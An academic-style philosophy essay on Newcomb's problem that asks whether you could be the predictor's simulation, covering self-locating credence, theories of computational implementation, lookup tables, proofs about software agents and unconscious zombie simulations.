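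Soares compares this to a coin toss under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. In his example, Carlsmith tosses a quantum coin and covers it with his hand. Once he looks, there will be one Carlsmith who saw heads and another who saw tails. Soares thinks it is a mistake to ask which of them he is before he looks, because the two have not yet diverged. He thinks this holds even if the coin is heavily biased towards heads, though one can then ask to what degree Carlsmith becomes each of them.

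If you are all of your copies, a single choice of yours in Newcomb's problem would happen twice, first in the computer before the predictor fills the box and then in the room. That choice settles both the prediction and what the person takes, so one-boxing leaves the person $999,000 better off than two-boxing. You can work this out without assigning a probability to being either copy.

If you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, the average gain from one-boxing on the uncertainty view is always half the gain on the multiple-location view, so the same act is best on both. The best act can differ if your credences are unequal. Suppose the clear box holds $500,000 and you are only 25% confident of being the simulation. On the uncertainty view, one-boxing loses $125,000 on average, so you should take both boxes. On the multiple-location view, one-boxing gains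 $500,000, so you should one-box.

The multiple-location view differs from causal decision theory (CDT) as usually understood, though it involves no backward causation, since each instance of you affects only what comes later. CDT usually evaluates what one body does at one time and holds fixed everything that this act does not cause, including what a copy does elsewhere. The multiple-location view rules out the possibility that you take one box while your simulation takes both. Soares criticizes CDT for allowing the same kind of possibility in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where it counts "I defect while my twin cooperates" as a possible outcome. Neal also notes that if an extremely faithful simulation is not distinct from the participant, then in some sense the prediction does not come before the choice.

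The multiple-location view does better than the uncertainty view on Carlsmith's case of the two selfish programs, because it gives them a reason to send the money. If you are both programs, you are choosing between $1,000,000 in each place and $1,000 in each place. Giving the programs hats of different colours removes this advantage, because their experiences then differ and "you" no longer refers to both. Soares has an answer that relies on a shared decision algorithm, which is much less than a shared mind. A later section discusses shared algorithms.

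### Whether one mind can have two bodies

In a dialogue Leibniz wrote in 1704, a character considers whether two people in similar but very distant spheres might be the same person, and calls the idea a "manifest absurdity". Tappenden (2017) argues in *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* that the idea is at least intelligible. He imagines many parallel universes, each containing an exactly similar observer with exactly similar apparatus, and supposes that all these organisms share one mind, which he calls Hydra. When Hydra speaks, many mouths make sounds but there is only one utterance. When she says that her apparatus has a mass of one kilogram, this is true because she is referring to a set of objects that each have that mass, not to their combined mass.

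One might object that a separate brain moves each hand, so each movement must have a separate mind behind it. Tappenden agrees that each movement has a local cause, but replies that this doesn't settle how brains are related to minds. Brains with the same structure might share a mind, just as they share a physical form. If Hydra opens a box that contains a duck in some universes and a rabbit in others, she splits into two observers, one exclaiming at a duck and the other at a rabbit. This account describes a mind with many bodies without contradiction, but it doesn't rule out the ordinary view that two minds can be exactly alike and still be two.

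The idea that several bodies share one mind is harder to apply when what they see differs slightly. In Tappenden's *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019), a subject called Triana has bodies in three identical rooms. One room receives a dark grey sample, one a medium grey and one a light grey. She can tell dark from light, but cannot tell either from medium. On seeing the samples she splits into two subjects, and the brain in the medium room belongs to both. Dakota's ring of coloured cells posed a similar problem for equal credence. Tappenden treats the case as odd but not paradoxical, but it shows that grouping bodies by "every instance of the same experience" does not always assign each body to only one person.

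Soares also thinks that quantum mechanics all but forces us to accept the multiple-location view. That is too strong, even if the many-worlds interpretation is correct. Saunders, in *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016), points out that we can instead take a person to be an entire history along one branch. Many people are then present before the coin is uncovered, exactly alike so far, and each can wonder which outcome lies ahead. Saunders concludes that whether there is any uncertainty depends on one's metaphysics of personal identity. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) even reaches the opposite conclusion to Soares's, that uncertainty about one's location is everywhere in a branching universe and that almost all our beliefs are about where we are in it. The coin therefore helps illustrate the multiple-location view but is little evidence for it.

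### Refusing to give a probability

*The Validity of Self-Locating Probabilities*, a LessWrong post by dadadarren, starts from a case like Elga's *Duplication*, in which a scientist clones you while you sleep. If someone picks one of the two at random, the probability of picking the original is 1/2. dadadarren accepts this, but denies that there is any probability that you are the original. dadadarren argues that you identify yourself directly, from your own point of view, and that no random pick or other process determined which of the two you would be. dadadarren calls this approach perspective-based reasoning.

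Suppose you repeat the cloning experiment every night, whoever you turn out to be, and count how often you were that night's original. dadadarren sees no reason for the proportion to settle at 1/2 or anywhere else. One commenter replied that if everyone the cloning produces predicted the next night from their own record, their predictions would be much less accurate overall than if they all said 50%. dadadarren answered that judging a prediction rule by the whole group's accuracy treats you as a random member of the group, which is the assumption in dispute. Both positions are consistent, and the experiment cannot show which is right.

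*Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT* applies the approach to Newcomb's problem and separates it into two problems. In the first, a predictor analyses you. You are an object of study and make no decision, just as a Plinko board does not decide where a ball dropped through its pegs will land. In the second, you make a decision from your own perspective and must regard it as unpredictable. The predictor's success is then only a statistical fact. For example, 90% of people might take one box while the predictor always guesses one box. CDT recommends taking both boxes, which is completely rational according to the post.

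Taking both boxes would be rational in that example, but the example is not Newcomb's problem. A predictor that always guesses one box is wrong about every two-boxer, and they all leave with $1,001,000, whereas Neal explicitly requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. It is also hard to see why analysis and decision should exclude each other, since we predict other people's decisions all the time and social life depends on it.

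The post reaches two-boxing by keeping the predictor's analysis out of your deliberation. Refusing to give a probability would not be enough. Without one, you can't weigh the possible $1,000 loss from one-boxing against the possible $1,000,000 gain, so CDT recommends nothing, much as it did when credence ranged from 0 to 1. Some decision rules don't need probabilities. One of them, minimising the most you could lose by choosing wrongly, favours one-boxing, because the worst mistake then costs $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

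Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, defends a more permissive position, on which you may have credences about which copy you are, but no consistent set of them is more rational than another. In part of the argument, five copies of you receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random and spend a year in comas, fed in proportion to their numbers. When they wake, each must bet on which number she has. If the copies want the most winnings in total, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they care about each copy in proportion to her body mass, and the one with 10 ends up more than twice as heavy as each of those with 1, they should all bet on 10. The copies act as if their credences differed between the two cases, but the only difference is how much they care about each copy. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, such credences express one's goals.

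On this view, a causal reasoner who gives no credence to being the simulation makes no mistake in taking both boxes, and one who gives it a credence of 1/2 makes no mistake in taking only one. In Adlam's betting cases, each copy's bet pays only that copy, so someone who does not care about a copy can ignore its bets. In Newcomb's problem, however, the simulation's choice affects what the person is paid, so you might have good reason to ask whether you are the simulation even if you do not care at all what happens to it.

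Adlam's position also applies only when the copies' experiences are exactly the same. If one copy wakes with sore eyes, "the copy with sore eyes" identifies one of them without using the word "I", and whether that copy has blue hair is an ordinary question about the world. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to tint the walls of the real room or the simulated one, and you see tinted walls. The probability that the tinted room is the simulated one is 1/2, so you should be 50% confident that you are the simulation, and under CDT you should take one box. If the predictor leaves both rooms plain, you can again rationally have any credence that you are the simulation. The right choice therefore depends on whether the predictor tints a room, which is uncomfortable, but the coloured shoes had a similar effect on the uncertainty view.

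Rejecting these probabilities need not lead to two-boxing. dadadarren accepts that CDT recommends committing in advance to one box, if you can. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) replaces probabilities about who you are with the probabilities of the possible worlds, what the copies care about, and the fact that they are identical. Armstrong also assumes that agents can commit themselves to a future decision, unless they will forget the commitment or come to want something else. Anyone who could commit on entering the examination room would commit to one box. If you hadn't made that commitment, taking one box later for this reason would mean accepting that you should do what you would have committed to, which CDT does not require.

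### Three simulations and a majority vote

Neal argues that the multiple-location view gives the wrong answer when the predictor runs several simulations. A predictor that cannot measure you perfectly might add some randomness to its simulations to represent what it does not know, run three of them and follow the majority. Suppose each of the four participants, one real and three simulated, decides at random and takes one box with probability *p*. A majority of the simulations take one box if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. The probability of this is

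*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The person receives the million with probability *q* and the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected payoff is

*u* = $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 6,000,000 × *p*(1 − *p*) = 1,000. The payoff is highest at the larger solution, *p* ≈ 0.99983, where it is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always taking one box. At that *p*, the person takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which adds about 17 cents on average. The opaque box is empty only if at least two simulations take both, which happens about once in 12 million times and costs about 8 cents on average.

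If the four participants were one person who necessarily made the same choice everywhere, randomising could not help. A single draw would determine all four choices, so the expected payoff would be $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1.

| Probability of taking one box | Expected payoff, four separate draws | Expected payoff, one shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000.00 | $1,000,000.00 |
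| 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | $999,833.47 |
| 0.9 | $972,100.00 | $900,100.00 |
| 0.5 | $500,500.00 | $500,500.00 |
| 0 | $1,000.00 | $1,000.00 |

Because randomising helps, Neal concludes that the real and simulated participants are not the same person. The gain is only eight cents, but any gain is enough for this argument.

The uncertainty view gives the same answer from the inside. You are one of four individuals and have credence 1/4 in being the real one, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. You have credence 3/4 in being a simulation, but then your choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). You are indifferent between the two acts when

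−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 = 0.

This again gives *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6,000, so *p* ≈ 0.99983. You are indifferent at that point, so you will not regret whichever act the draw gives you. If you considered a slightly higher *p*, two-boxing would look better and you would lower *p* again, and the reverse holds for a slightly lower *p*.

### Sharing a choice of probability

A defender of the multiple-location view can accept all of these figures. Soares says that copies are the same person only while they make the same observations, and participants with different draws soon observe different things. They share the earlier decision to randomise with a certain probability. If you are all four participants when you choose *p*, you should choose the value that maximises *u*, which is 0.99983. You then split, as Hydra did on opening her box. The calculation refutes the claim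 that copies of one person must always act alike, but Soares's view does not imply that claim once the copies' random draws differ.

The defender also has to explain why you should still take both boxes once you have drawn "take both". The participants who draw this are still alike, so on this view they still choose together. If they follow the draw, the person gains $1,000 if the person is among them and loses $1,000,000 if at least two simulations are. Given that at least one participant has drawn "take both", following the draw is worth about $125 more on average than switching to one box, so the result gives them no reason to abandon the plan.

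The multiple-location view does better here in one respect. Neal's participant assumes that the others will use the same *p*, and the condition for indifference has a second solution, near 0.00017. If you expect the others to take one box less often than that, two-boxing looks better. If they all reason in the same way, they all end up taking both boxes, and the person receives $1,000. CDT alone cannot prevent this, because a single simulation cannot change the majority when the other two are sure to take both. Someone choosing for all four at once would never choose that outcome. Neal does have a remedy. In discussing a different problem, he follows the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in preferring the stable solution with the highest expected payoff. But this adds a rule to CDT, whereas the multiple-location view gets the result from its definition of "you".

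The example also counts somewhat against the view that any credence will do. If you are a causal reasoner, only a credence of exactly 1/4 in being the real participant gives you the best value of *p*. With a credence of 1/2, you would choose about 0.9995, and your expected payoff would be 25 cents below $1,000,000, which is worse than never randomising. Adlam could reply that this only confirms that credences follow from goals. But the goal here is just for the person to receive as much as possible, and anyone who accepts the simulation argument for one-boxing already has that goal.

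## What a predictor must run before it has implemented you

So far the predictor has always run a model that thinks as you do. It could instead sort people into groups, look up a stored answer, or prove a theorem about how you decide. If it never runs a model of you, you cannot be the model. The table orders four methods by how directly they reproduce your deliberation.

| Predictor | How it reaches a forecast | Could you be in it? |
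|---|---|---|
| Category predictor | Checks how people in your group usually choose | No |
| Lookup table | Finds the entry for your situation | Not during the lookup, but perhaps in whatever process filled the table |
| Proof | Derives your choice from your source code | Only if the proof works through your deliberation |
| Emulation | Runs a detailed copy of your deliberation | Yes, if functionalism is true |

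### Sorting people into groups

Neal explains how someone could build a category predictor today. The predictor needs to know each group's share of the population and the proportion of its members who take one box. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice in a person's group, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Neal wants equal accuracy for both, so the predictor can instead forecast one box for everyone in the smaller group and a random 14% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of each, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one box.

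The predictor has to use some deceit to collect its data, because people may not do what they say they would do. It must convince a sample of people that they face a real predictor with a stated accuracy, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past participants. If the sample's choices don't support that accuracy, the predictor tells new people a lower figure, and repeats this until the figure is true.

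An experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992 suggests this could work. They told 40 participants that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but the psychologists later found a simple rule based on the earlier answers that would have correctly predicted 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because the psychologists tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to choose it. Neal stipulates the 80% accuracy in his story of the Norwegian and Italian town, though one of his worked examples reaches 94%.

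To forecast your choice, this predictor finds your group, consults numbers describing other people's choices, and perhaps draws a random number. The case requires that you not know how your group usually chooses, or you could work out what is in the box before choosing. But being unsure which group you belong to differs from being unsure whether you are a simulation, because whichever group you are in, you are a person in a room with a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty.

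If you were one of the people the predictor deceived to collect its data, your choice would slightly affect its later forecasts about others, but not your own winnings, which are all that Neal's participants care about.

Neal supports taking both boxes here by comparing the town to a case like Nozick's medical example, in which a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Almost everyone agrees that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke in that case. In the town, a shared upbringing or a popular book may act like the lesion, influencing both your choice and the choices the predictor counted. Neal thinks that if you knew exactly which causes were at work, you would see that you should take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the causes are, he concludes that you should also take both boxes when you don't know them.

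The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects that last step. Your choice is evidence about the box only until you learn the cause, so Ahmed sees nothing wrong with choosing differently once you know it. This is the old dispute between EDT and CDT, and the possibility that you are a simulation doesn't settle it here.

### When a process carries out a computation

To judge the other methods, we need to know when a physical process carries out, or "implements", a particular computation. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that implementation is so easy to satisfy that we can learn nothing about minds from it. Chalmers sets out Putnam's argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

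A finite-state automaton is a list of states with rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and we want to match it to the states of a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The radiation and gravity acting on the rock keep changing, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can call its states during the first minute s1, those during the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. If we define *a* as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and *b* as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence *abababa*, just as the automaton goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

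If a system implemented a computation whenever its successive states could be labeled as the computation's steps, a functionalist would have to accept that rocks have minds. It would also be pointless to ask which predictors contain you, because even a category predictor's filing cabinet would implement you. You could label the cabinet's successive states as stages of your deliberation, and label the last one "takes one box" if the predictor then filled the opaque box.

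Putnam matched the rock only to a trace, the sequence of states an automaton goes through on a single run. Chalmers replies that an implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that never arise. Whenever the system is in a state of kind *a*, however it got there, it must move to one of kind *b*. The rock fails this test because a slight change in its surroundings could have put it in a state of neither kind. An automaton may also have rules for states it does not enter on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those states.

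Chalmers improves Putnam's construction to show that this reply needs strengthening. He gives the rock a clock, which steps reliably through a fixed sequence, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Different dial settings can then stand for the starting points that the actual run missed, so the rock implements every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since a videotape of his life could go through the right sequence of states without thinking.

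Automata with inputs are harder to implement trivially, but it is still too easy. If a system has a dial and keeps a record of every input so far, it implements every automaton with the same pattern of inputs and outputs. For example, a machine that has a dial, stores its inputs and just prints zero would count as implementing a program that works out whether a number is prime and then prints zero either way.

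Chalmers therefore describes a computation as a combinatorial state automaton, whose states consist of many components, as a computer's memory consists of many cells. In an implementation, each component has its own physical region, and the components must affect one another as the rules require, whatever combination of values they have. A system could fake this only if each region recorded the previous state of every other region. A system with three regions would then triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger.

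Chalmers admits that his definition is imperfect. It still counts these impossibly large fakes as implementations, and it may exclude ordinary computers that move data around in memory. But it gives sensible results for predictors. A category predictor has no parts that correspond to your memories and reasons and affect one another as those do, whereas an emulation does if it represents each of your neurons separately and updates each one according to how the others would affect it.

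*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers's reply will not satisfy someone who thinks a trace is enough for a mind. But the simulation argument for one-boxing needs more than a trace anyway, because your deliberation in the simulation has to affect the forecast. Suppose the predictor films you deliberating and later plays the film to see which boxes you take. The pictures of you weighing the arguments do not cause the picture of you reaching for a box, so even if you could be inside the film, your deliberation there would make no difference to the forecast.

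Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. So a predictor's computer might implement you even if the predictor meant to model something else. But you would only have a reason to take one box if the forecast depended on what that implementation of you chose.

### A table of everything you might do

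Lookup tables are harder to judge, because they can give the right answer in every situation without any process that resembles thinking. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for up to an hour. People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time, and a large team of programmers lists every string in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time you type a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with the whole conversation so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence.

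The machine replies sensibly to anything you type, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He contrasts it with a two-way radio, through which your words reach a person who thinks of a reply. The programmers who wrote the machine's table did all their thinking before the conversation began, so if the machine makes a clever pun, one of them had already thought of it.

Block extends the idea beyond conversation. If your senses can register only finitely many different patterns in a given time, programmers could in principle list every sequence of experience and the right response to each. A predictor's table might have an entry for each way events in the room could unfold, with the box or boxes you would take. Such a table would be enormous. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 sequences of 20 words.

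This table passes the simpler version of Chalmers's test because it contains correct responses to events that never happen. Chalmers is troubled that an infinite lookup table might be as conscious as a person if minds depended only on simple automata. The predictor's table fails the test for interacting parts. To find an entry, the predictor compares a description of the room with the descriptions in the table, and no part of this process plays the role of your memories or reasons.

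*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. That would weaken Block's case against defining intelligence by behaviour. But the lookup table would still not implement you, because looking up an answer involves no deliberation like yours.

You may still have been present when the predictor filled the table. Block suggests that the programmers might imitate his Aunt Bertha, using a psychological or physiological theory to work out exactly what she would say. Whether she was ever present in that process depends on how they applied the theory. If they ran a detailed simulation of her for every entry, each answer records a choice one of the simulations made. If you could be the simulation that produced the entry for your room, your choice causes the prediction, even if the predictor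 reads the entry years later.

A table would contain many simulated choices that the predictor never uses, but this need not change what you should do. Suppose your room is equally likely to be any of 100 colours. The predictor simulates you once in a room of each colour, records the choices, and later reads the entry for the real room's colour. You see green walls. You could be the real person in a green room, the simulation whose entry the predictor will read, or a green-room simulation whose entry it will ignore because the real room is another colour.

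Thirding gives the first two possibilities a credence of 1/101 each and the third 99/101. The expected gain from taking one box is then

(1/101) × $1,000,000 − (1/101) × $1,000 ≈ $9,891.

On halfing, the first two get 1/200 each and the gain is $4,995. Adding more colours makes the gain smaller but never negative, because you are always as likely to be the simulation that counts as to be the person. The earlier threshold of 1/1001 does not apply, since it assumed your choice always mattered if you were a simulation.

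The predictor could also fill the table by observing you. It might have put you through the same experience last week and then erased your memory of it. Last week's occasion is then a location, just as a simulation is, because you cannot tell whether it is last week or now. If you remember last week's choice, you know that this is the later occasion and that your present choice cannot affect the forecast.

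### Proving what you will do

A software agent has source code, and a predictor can sometimes prove what a program will do without running it. For example, if a program tests whether a number is prime but prints zero either way, you can prove what it will print without running the test. Similarly, an agent might spend an hour comparing arguments about Newcomb's problem and then take both boxes whatever it concludes. A predictor could ignore the hour of reasoning and read only the last instruction.

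A predictor that uses such a proof can be perfectly accurate without reproducing the agent's deliberation. An agent that knows this has no reason to think it might be inside the proof. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes. The predictor can foresee that and leave the opaque box empty.

Other proofs come much closer to running the program. If the agent's choice depends on how its reasoning turns out, the proof may have to derive the state after each step from the state before it. The predictor then carries out the agent's computation in another notation. By Chalmers's test, the predictor's computer may implement the agent if separate parts of the derivation correspond to the parts of the program's state and affect one another in the same way. Many proofs will fall between these extremes, for example by showing that a whole class of possible thoughts leads to the same choice. They may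 keep the structure of the decision while leaving out most of the agent's experience, as the coarse models in a later section do.

An agent therefore cannot tell from the word "proof" whether it might be in the process, and it will not always know which method the predictor used. Neal leaves aside cases where you merely suspect a simulation, but we can assess them with the earlier threshold for one-boxing. Let *s* be your prior credence that the predictor ran one faithful simulation of you, rather than using a method that could not contain you. Your credence in being the simulation is *s*/2 on halfing and *s*/(1 + *s*) on thirding. This exceeds the threshold of 1/1001 when *s* is above about 0.2% on halfing or 0.1% on thirding. With the usual prizes, a causal reasoner should take both boxes only if it is very confident that the predictor did not run such a simulation.

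### From accuracy to simulation

Neal thinks you can often infer a simulation from the predictor's record alone. One can set out his argument in five steps:

1. The predictor is right about almost everyone, say 99.99% of one-boxers and 99.99% of two-boxers.
2. Some people's choices depend on small details of their brains and surroundings.
3. Those details differ too much between people for a statistical pattern in other people's choices to capture their effects.
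4. The predictor must therefore measure the details and use knowledge of how brains work to calculate what follows from them.
5. To make that calculation, the predictor has to simulate the person's thoughts.

The first two steps lead to the others only if enough people are hard to predict. Suppose the predictor guesses at random about these people and is right about everyone else. It can still be 99.99% accurate if they make up no more than one in 5,000 people in each group, one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal's examples of broken pencil leads and stray memories make it plausible that more people than that are hard to predict, but nobody has measured how many.

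Accuracy also depends on how well group membership predicts people's choices. In Neal's example with 94% accuracy, 10% of people belong to a group where 40% take one box, and nobody outside the group does. If everyone in the group took one box, the predictor could be right every time just by checking membership. Neal excludes some easy populations, such as those in which everyone makes the same choice or nobody thinks carefully. He does not exclude a population split into one group that always takes one box and another that never does, though real people are unlikely to divide so cleanly.

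A more serious gap is that the argument concerns the predictor's overall record, while you need to know what it did in your case. In the 2006 paper, Neal grants that some actions are easy to predict and claims only that this choice must be difficult to predict for at least some people. A predictor could simulate those people and predict everyone else's choices by a method that takes less computation.

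In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines people who have evolved the ability to make resolutions they cannot later reconsider. If you irrevocably resolve to take one box before the predictor examines you, it can predict your choice, perhaps just by detecting the resolution. The resolution itself would cause the predictor to fill the box, so you could justify making it without thinking you might be a simulation.

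This is a problem for someone who always takes one box because of the simulation argument. The predictor may not need to simulate anyone so consistent, which weakens their reason for taking one box. If they waver, they become harder to predict, and their reason gets stronger again. This cycle usually doesn't start, because they should still take one box as long as they think there is more than about a 0.2% chance that the predictor simulated them anyway.

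Prediction by proof challenges the last step, since someone might find a way to calculate a choice without reproducing the thoughts that lead to it. In 2006, Neal argued that his opponents had to give at least a hint of how an accurate predictor could work without simulation or backward causation. Proof is one such method for software agents. Nobody has proposed anything comparable for human beings, and it is hard to see how a proof could anticipate the effect of a broken pencil lead without following the deliberation in some detail. So if a person is still undecided when the predictor examines them, near-perfect accuracy is good but not conclusive evidence of a simulation.

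Low accuracy does not rule out a simulation. Neal describes a predictor that simulates people almost perfectly but has a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes incorrectly. The predictor's record might be no better than a category predictor's, yet you could still be the simulation.

### Copying people and copying programs

In a world governed by classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure every molecule in your body without disturbing you and calculate what you would do. Since quantum mechanics rules out an exact copy, Neal's argument depends on whether an approximate one is good enough. The predictor would also have to isolate the room from the outside world, because anything you saw or heard could change your mind. If its computer were too slow to finish before you began deliberating, Neal suggests it could slow time for you by placing you in a strong gravitational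 field, though he calls such methods utterly impractical.

A slightly inaccurate simulation might choose differently from you, because your choice could depend on the exact strength or timing of your reaction to a thought. Such errors reduce the predictor's accuracy before they give you any way to tell that you are not the simulation. If the simulated pencil lead holds and the real one breaks, the two deliberations may have felt the same until then, and even afterwards you would not know whether you were the simulation. Under CDT, the expected gain from one-boxing does not depend on what your counterpart chooses, so an imperfect simulation can still support the argument, as long as you could be in it.

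Software agents running on ordinary digital computers avoid these problems. Engineers design the hardware so that programs can copy its states exactly, despite the quantum physics underneath. If the agent's surroundings are also digital, with no camera or other input from outside, a predictor can copy them too and run both on a faster computer. It can then learn what the agent will choose before the original starts to deliberate.

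Neal doubts whether a software agent should choose the way a human should, partly because exact copying raises the question of whether an artificial intelligence and its duplicate in identical surroundings are two conscious beings or one. A predictor with exact access to a program can also look for a proof of what the program will do, instead of simulating it. A software agent can be more confident than a human that a faithful simulation of it is possible, but less confident that an accurate predictor had to run one.

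## Unconscious simulations

A predictor's simulation might work through your deliberation step by step, reach the choice you would reach, and have no experience at all while doing so. Philosophers call something that functions like a conscious person but lacks experience a zombie. If the simulation is a zombie, you seem to have a simple way of working out which of the two you are:

1. I am conscious.
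2. The simulation is not conscious.
3. So I am not the simulation.

Anyone who accepts this argument is certain of being the person, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes.

Neal accepts the reasoning but rejects the second premise because he is a functionalist. In a footnote, he considers readers who think a detailed simulation would be a zombie. He agrees that these readers know they are not the simulation, since they know they are not zombies. He thinks they should treat the simulation's forecast like one based on church membership or bowling scores, and so take both boxes, but he does not argue for this.

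Neal's comparison of a zombie simulation to a category predictor needs some defence, because only the simulation follows your reasoning. If a stray memory would change your mind, it would change the simulation's choice too. This makes the forecast more accurate, but it doesn't give you any more influence over it. The predictor calculated the forecast from earlier measurements of your brain, which is now producing your choice. If you are certain that you are the person and not the simulation, your choice comes too late to affect the forecast, so Neal's comparison holds under causal decision theory.

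### The simulation reaches the same conclusion

The obvious reply is that the simulation will go through the same argument. In Aaronson's comic version from 2005, you announce that you will prove you are real by pinching yourself, and your simulated double says and does the same. The thought "I am conscious" fails as proof for the same reason. Whatever process leads you to that thought has a counterpart in the simulation, which concludes that it is the person and takes both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and you get $1,000, as does everyone who reasons this way.

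Consciousness is an unusually poor way to tell who you are. In Carlsmith's example, writing on the wall identifies each room, and the person ends up with more than if neither occupant could tell which room they were in.

| How the person can tell | What the simulation concludes | What they take | The person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing on the wall | It is the simulation | The simulation takes one box, the person both | $1,001,000 |
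| The person cannot tell | It could be either | Each takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| The person's own consciousness | It is the person | Each takes both boxes | $1,000 |

The writing helps because it leads the person and the simulation to different thoughts. If the simulation is faithful, a difference in consciousness cannot make their thoughts differ. You might plan to take both boxes if you are conscious and one box if not, but the simulation would apply the same plan, judge itself conscious and take both.

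So the belief that you are conscious costs you nearly a million dollars. That alone is no reason to think it false or unjustified. If someone offered you a million dollars to doubt that you had a headache, the offer would not be evidence about whether you had one. The reply refutes the argument only if the simulation's mistake gives you a reason to doubt that you are conscious.

### Whether a zombie's mistake should worry you

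Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), discusses a closely related problem, the paradox of phenomenal judgment. A phenomenal judgment is a judgment about your own experience, such as "I'm having a red sensation now". Chalmers defines judgments by what they dispose someone to say, infer and do, so zombies can make them too. He holds that no physical description of a brain logically guarantees that its owner has experiences. But talking about experience is behaviour, and brain processes should be enough to explain it, so an explanation of why you claim to be conscious never needs to mention consciousness.

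Chalmers imagines a zombie twin in another universe who is physically identical to him but not conscious. The twin still writes about the mysteries of consciousness, says he loves deep greens and purples, argues with materialists, and pities his own zombie twin for lacking consciousness. Whatever explains the twin's claims also explains Chalmers's, since the same processes go on in both. If a predictor's model of you were a zombie, it would exist in our universe and be made of different material from you, but the processes that led it to call itself conscious would be organised in the same way as yours.

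Non-dualists can face this problem too. Chalmers thinks it arises almost as strongly if consciousness is physical but nobody could deduce it from a physical description. One possible solution is the physicist Avshalom Elitzur's view that consciousness affects what the brain does. A simulation without consciousness might then become inaccurate just when you started to think about your experience, unless the predictor added something with the same effects.

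Two arguments suggest that your judgment that you are conscious is not knowledge. The first assumes that a judgment is justified by the mechanism that produced it. The zombie's judgment is then as justified as yours. But the zombie is systematically wrong about its experience, so its judgment is surely unjustified, and therefore so is yours. The second assumes that you can know about a thing only if it has a suitable causal connection to your belief. For example, you don't know that John is in the pool if neither John nor the pool helped cause your belief that he is. Likewise, if experience does not cause your judgments about it, you don't know about it. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker used arguments like these to conclude that zombies are impossible, as is any unconscious functional equivalent of you. If he was right, the second premise of the argument from consciousness is false, since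 any faithful simulation of you would be conscious.

Chalmers answers both arguments by saying that having an experience itself justifies your belief that you have it. A sceptic can describe a case where everything seems the same to you but there is no table, because there is a gap between you and the table. Nobody can describe such a case for consciousness, because your experience is part of how things seem. Chalmers replies "So what?" to the objection that your zombie twin would say the same thing, since the twin lacks your evidence. On this account, your belief is still justified even though the simulation's mistake makes it costly.

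The mistake could matter under a different theory of knowledge, reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. The process that makes people judge themselves conscious is normally reliable. But if the predictor has run a zombie copy of you, that process has just run twice on the question of whether you are the conscious one, and was wrong once. You would then resemble O'Leary in the boot of his car, who could not rely on his memory because he knew that it misled someone in a matching state. Your credence in being the simulation might rise to about 1/2, and you should take one box. However, Elga's principle would not support this step, because it concerns subjectively indistinguishable states, and a zombie has no experience for yours to match.

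Chalmers rejects reliabilism here because he thinks you are certain that you are conscious, but you could never be certain that a reliable connection was holding. Bayne argues in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments* that Chalmers's own account cannot provide certainty either. Distracted people misjudge their experiences, so full justification requires conditions such as paying attention, and you cannot be certain that those conditions hold. In an online reply, Chalmers says that you can still be certain of having an experience, even if you are uncertain whether your belief in it is fully justified.

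With the usual prizes, a two-boxer needs to be only slightly more than 99.9% confident of not being the zombie. Distraction can make you misjudge how bad a pain is, but it is a much larger step to say that you might be having no experience at all. So even if Bayne is right, the argument from consciousness probably still works. The people most likely to reject it think all your evidence consists of functional states that the simulation shares, and most of them will think the simulation is conscious too.

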